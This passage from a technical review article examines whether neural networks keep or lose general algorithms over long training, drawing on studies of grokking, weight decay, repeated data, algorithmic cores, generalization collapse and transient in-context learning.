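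On this kind of test, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on standard tests stayed stable. One more training step barely changed the model's answers, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without eliminating them, so the swings were not momentary noise.

Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which ones win. They did not identify the circuits, so this remains a hypothesis. But a model that goes back to answering 4 must still be able to continue the pattern. Training puts little pressure on the model to lose that ability, because continuing a pattern is often the right way to predict text, as in a numbered list. A memorised table for modular addition, by contrast,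 has no use once the general circuit works.

### Weight decay in a single pass

Pretraining recipes commonly set weight decay to 0.1, a tenth of the value Power and colleagues used in most of their experiments. Learning rates are often lower too. The usual learning rate in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) was 0.0006. At these settings, weight decay alone would take about 11,600 steps to halve a weight, compared with about 700 in the grokking experiments.

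In a single pass over the data, weight decay seems to act mainly by changing the effective learning rate. Shrinking the weights means that a training step of a given size changes them proportionally more. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) describes the resulting balance, in which the norm of a weight matrix settles in proportion to √(η/λ) and the relative change per step is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Quadrupling the weight decay therefore halves the norm and doubles the relative change per step.

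*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained a model with 124 million parameters without weight decay, adjusting the learning rate to match the effective rate of a run with a weight decay of 0.1. This reproduced that run's loss curve. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), billion-parameter models trained for one pass over 96 billion tokens converged faster without weight decay.

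These results concern the loss, which might not reflect a change in how a model handles rare cases. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) found that larger weight decay in pretraining made simple categories easier to separate in a model's internal activity and led to larger gains from later fine-tuning. Weight decay can therefore change a model in ways that don't show up in the loss, but larger gains from fine-tuning are not evidence that a general algorithm has replaced heuristics.

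### Many passes over limited text

Grokking can occur on language tasks if researchers recreate the laboratory conditions. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer transformer to judge whether film reviews were positive, starting with weights ten times their usual size. The model soon fitted its training reviews but stayed at chance on new ones until about step 350,000, when its accuracy on them jumped to about 87%.

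They also found that networks generalised only weakly below a critical amount of data, which was greater for larger networks. They define this amount by test accuracy, whereas Varma and colleagues define the critical size for modular addition by the efficiency of two circuits. The change was more gradual than in arithmetic. The experiment shows that networks can grok on language data, but these networks classify reviews instead of predicting text, so it doesn't show that grokking occurs in ordinary pretraining.

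Repeated data is becoming more relevant to pretraining because developers' computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with repeated passes over the same 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, loss on held-out text rose after too many passes. They then searched for the best settings for each model size.

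| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

For the largest model, weight decay at the peak learning rate shrinks each weight by 0.32% per step, about three times as fast as in most of the original grokking experiments. Other results also support using stronger decay when data is repeated. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that raising decay from 0.1 to 0.3 helped, as did raising it again to 0.5. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a large improvement from strong decay with 100 million tokens.

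The benefit in these experiments is reduced overfitting rather than a late recovery from it. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes how, without extra regularisation, repeated text usually adds almost nothing after a few passes, and further training then makes the held-out loss worse. But 16 passes are too few to rule out a much later recovery, since the test loss in modular division also rose for a long time before it fell. Kim and colleagues tested their models on three general benchmarks, but did not examine whether the models had learned general rules.

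Held-out loss can also be a poor measure of what models learn from repeated data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on worked solutions kept getting more accurate on reasoning benchmarks with more passes over the data, even though their predictions on held-out solutions looked increasingly overfitted. Part of the gain may come from models finishing more of their answers, up from 24% after one pass to about 89% after 32. The study suggests that repetition may bring out abilities the models already had from pretraining.

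### A test for shared structure

In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) tested more directly whether long training leads a model to merge duplicate solutions. They created up to eight copies of a vocabulary, so that "apple" had a different symbol in each, and wrote each training text in one of them. The copies differed only in their symbols, so a model could learn English once and use it for all of them. If it learned each copy separately, it would represent the same knowledge more than once.

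The models mostly failed to share what they learned across vocabularies, even after a million steps. A model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many steps to reach a given loss with eight vocabularies as with one. A shared solution was available, because the model learned as efficiently as with a single vocabulary when matching words began training with identical representations.

The researchers then added examples that gave the same text in two vocabularies. The models quickly learned to translate, but usually didn't share the rest of their knowledge between vocabularies. In a model with 15 million parameters, sharing improved markedly only with eight vocabularies. When three-quarters of the data consisted of translations, raising the weight decay to 0.2 produced the same improvement with six vocabularies, but not with five. Without translations, changing the weight decay made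 almost no difference.

These runs were long, but their weight decay was weak. At their learning rate of 0.00002, even a weight decay of 0.2 shrinks the weights over a million steps only about as much as 4,000 steps at Power and colleagues' usual settings. The much stronger decay that Kim and colleagues found best for repeated data might still merge the copies, but Howe and Wingate did not test it.

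## Whether the general solution lasts

Longer training can fix a model only if the general solution survives further training (premise 5). Most grokking experiments can't test this because they usually end soon after test accuracy peaks. Researchers who trained for longer found that a network can change a great deal after it has generalised, sometimes for the worse.

### A general circuit that keeps growing

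Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, measured how much of a network's internal activity its algorithm takes up. A layer whose activity consists of 128 numbers has 128 dimensions, but the algorithm may need only a few of them. To find these, Schiffman records the layer's activity on many inputs in a matrix H, and how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in that activity in a matrix J. A direction matters only if the activity varies along it and the outputs respond to it, so the method picks out the strongest directions in the product

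H·Jᵀ

Together, these directions are a candidate for what Schiffman calls an algorithmic core. Ablations test whether the candidate is sufficient and necessary. It is sufficient if the network still performs the task when everything else in the layer is removed, and necessary if removing the core reduces performance to about chance.

Schiffman trained three transformers with weight decay on addition modulo 53. All three grokked at around epoch 800, and compact cores formed at the same time. Inside the core, adding 1 to an input acted as a set of rotations, as the Fourier algorithm requires. When Schiffman continued training to epoch 20,000, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. When Schiffman switched off weight decay after grokking, the core stayed compact.

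The networks kept the algorithm as their cores grew. About the same number of dimensions was enough to preserve performance, but Schiffman had to remove more dimensions to break the network because it now did the same calculation many times over. By the end, it used nearly all of the 26 frequencies available for a modulus of 53, although one would be enough in principle.

Weight decay encourages this redundancy because it favours several small weights over one large one. If one frequency has to give the right answer a lead of 1 by itself, the cost is 1² = 1. If four equally useful frequencies contribute a quarter each, the cost is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4. In Schiffman's fuller version, training looks for the amplitudes a_k that minimise

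Σ a_k²  subject to  Σ a_k·(1 − cos(2πk/p)) ≥ δ

where p is the modulus, k is the frequency and δ is the lead the right answer needs over its neighbour. The best solution uses every frequency. For p = 53 it costs about a tenth as much as using the single best one, provided the network can store the frequencies without much overlap.

A solution with a small norm can therefore still use many dimensions. In a world model, weight decay might preserve a correct map while adding redundant encodings of it, which would make the map harder for researchers to find and test. Something similar may already have happened in language models. Schiffman studied how six of them complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Between 6 and 51 dimensions were enough to pick the right name, but disabling the ability took between 16 and 143. These were finished models, so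 the gap doesn't show that their cores had grown during training.

Schiffman suggests reducing weight decay towards zero soon after a network has learned its task, to keep the solution compact. This may be risky, because in other experiments weight decay seems to keep the general solution in place.

### Accuracy that falls again

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a network without weight decay for 10 million steps on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. To produce grokking, they made its initial weights eight times larger than usual. The network fitted its training images early, and its accuracy on new images peaked at around a million steps. That accuracy then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this anti-grokking, and unlike ungrokking, it happened without any change to the training data.

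With a weight decay of 0.01, accuracy dipped slightly after its peak and then stayed high. This decay is weak because, at the experiment's learning rate, it would take about 139,000 steps to halve a weight, but 10 million steps is enough for 72 halvings.

Prakash and Martin wanted to detect the collapse without test data. For each layer's weight matrix W, they calculated the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. In a trained layer, the frequency of large eigenvalues of size x is roughly proportional to x^(−α), so a smaller α means more very large ones. According to the theory they use, an α of 2 is ideal and a lower value indicates overfitting. The average α fell from 4.0 before the network generalised to 2.9 at peak accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. This is the order the theory predicts, though accuracy did not peak at an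 α of 2.

Their other warning sign is the correlation trap, an unusually large eigenvalue that remains after they shuffle the entries of W to destroy any pattern among them. A likely cause is that a few individual weights have become enormous. After the collapse, the first layer had an average of 7.5 traps. But the network with weight decay also developed traps, two in the first layer and one in the second, and its accuracy hardly fell. A trap therefore doesn't prove that a network has stopped generalising.

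Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, report a similar decline in a transformer that adds modulo 113. Its average test accuracy fell from 97% in the grokking phase to 68% later. The abstract overstates this drop by calling it a return to chance, since guessing would score below 1%.

The transformer retained at least part of the Fourier algorithm. Its logits, averaged over all pairs of numbers, still followed the same three frequencies as before, but those frequencies' share of the embedding had fallen from 89% to 12%. Schiffman's networks also spread their calculation over many frequencies and could still add. To tell harmless redundancy from decay, researchers have to test whether the additional frequencies help produce the right answer.

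*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) repeats the digit experiment with the same test for traps, and again finds a larger drop without weight decay. Pearce and colleagues had also seen a small network without weight decay go from generalising to memorising. The cause of the late collapse is still unclear. The digit networks all used the AdamW optimiser, which can take sizeable steps even when the slopes of the loss are tiny, so the optimiser may have contributed to the collapse. Prakash and Martin call for tests with other optimisers. They don't list a weight decay setting for the modular addition network, so that result doesn't show whether weight decay would have prevented the decline.

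### When stored answers replace a flexible method

In-context learning is the ability to work out a task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. It is more general than recalling answers stored during training because it also works on examples the network has never seen. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a network can learn to do this and later stop doing it.

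Each training sequence had eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by one more picture to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the last picture, so the network could copy their label. But every character kept its label throughout training, so the network could also memorise the labels. To find out which method a network was using, the team tested it on sequences where the labels were 0 and 1, assigned at random each time, so a network that relied on memorised labels would score 50%.

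Scores on this test rose and then fell over training runs of up to 50 million steps. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it did not show that the network was losing an ability. An earlier study with the same set-up had stopped training at 500,000 steps, before scores peaked, when in-context learning still appeared stable.

Adding layers made no consistent difference, but using more characters slowed the decline of in-context learning. A penalty on squared weights seemed to prevent the decline, at least for as long as the team trained the network, though the decline returned when the penalty was too strong. Singh and colleagues infer that in-context learning needs a smaller norm than memorised labels do. They describe the disappearance of in-context learning as the opposite of grokking, since the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one.

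The circuit-efficiency theory shows how a penalty could reverse the outcome. Let L_f and L_s be the training losses of the flexible and stored solutions, P_f and P_s their parameter norms, and β the strength of the penalty. The flexible solution has the lower total if

(β/2)·(P_s² − P_f²) > L_f − L_s

If storing the labels lowers the loss by 0.001 but adds 200 to the squared norm, any β above 0.00001 favours the flexible solution.

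Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied the switch away from in-context learning in a two-layer transformer. The strategy that replaced it relied only partly on memorisation. The network had stored which label belonged to which character, but it could use these pairings only if the right label appeared somewhere in the sequence.

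The two strategies shared much of their circuitry. In both, the second layer found a label in the sequence and copied it, and the switch came from a change in the first layer. This sharing also helps to explain why the flexible strategy, in-context learning, appeared at all. Networks struggled to learn it from data that only it could solve, but they learned it quickly when the team gave them the second layer of a network that had already switched to stored labels.

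To explain why the flexible strategy then lost, the team built a simplified model in which the loss is

L = (L_f + μ)·L_s + competition

Here L_f and L_s measure how far each strategy still is from being fully learned, and the last term penalises having both. If μ is above zero, the flexible strategy alone can't bring the loss to zero, so the stored strategy eventually replaces it. If μ is zero, the strategy that forms first can stay.

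A likely reason for this disadvantage is that the flexible strategy has to match two different pictures of the same character. The team therefore made the matching picture in the sequence identical to the one the network had to label. In-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

### How much variety makes the general method last

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) varied how much a network would have to memorise. They generated K ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state, and trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from them.

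A network can solve this task for any chain by counting what has followed the current state so far, or it can recognise which of the K training chains it is reading and recall that chain's probabilities. The second method needs less evidence. Suppose state A has come up three times, followed by B each time. If every set of probabilities was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate for B from counting is 4/13, or 31%. A network that recognises the chain and has stored the true figure, say 80%, can predict 80%.

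The result depended on K.

| Number of training chains | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The network memorises the chains and never learns to count what follows each state |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It learns the general method, then replaces it with memorised chains |
| Above about 7,000 | It learns the general method and should keep it |

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the network learns the general method compared with how quickly it memorises. The threshold roughly doubled when the team slowed learning of the general method, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was reading. With 94 chains, some networks found the general method and others never did, although they differed only in their random seed.

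The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. No experiment can run long enough to show that a network keeps a solution forever, so Gibson and colleagues estimated the threshold from how long the general phase lasted. Its length grew roughly in proportion to (7,000 − K)^(−2), which puts the threshold at about 7,000. Close to the threshold, halving the distance to it makes the phase last about four times as long. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorised, put the threshold at about 5,000.

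Testing a network only on new sequences from its training chains would not reveal that it had lost the general method. A network that has memorised those chains predicts such sequences better than it did before, and fails only on chains it has never seen.

### Why a phase ends

Some phases end because training finds a solution that does better under the same conditions. This is how weight decay removes a memorised addition table, and how memorised chains replace the general method when K is between 94 and 7,000. Other phases end because the conditions change, as in ungrokking. The swings in OLMo3's answers may be another example, if recent training data cause them, as Wen and colleagues suspect.

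A network that loses a general solution may not regain it when the original training conditions return. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data that only the stored-label strategy could solve, then switched to data that normally produces in-context learning. If the stored-label strategy had fully formed before the switch, in-context learning never appeared.

The late collapse on digits is harder to classify. The data and the objective stayed the same, and nobody has shown that the collapsed network had found a better solution. Without weight decay, many settings of the weights fit 1,000 images perfectly, and training may have drifted from one that generalised to one that did not.

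Further training can therefore replace a general algorithm, just as it can replace a memorised table. The network's first solution is largely the one it can learn fastest. It ends up with the solution that has the lower total of training loss and any weight penalty, provided it has the capacity for that solution and trains long enough to reach it.

On this account, the random-walk taxi model seems fairly likely to keep its map. Its training data contain so many walks and so few repeats that the model gains little from storing individual routes, and Beckmann and colleagues' smaller model was still getting better at locating junctions when its training ended. A model would be more likely to lose its map if it made many passes over a small set of routes with little or no weight decay.
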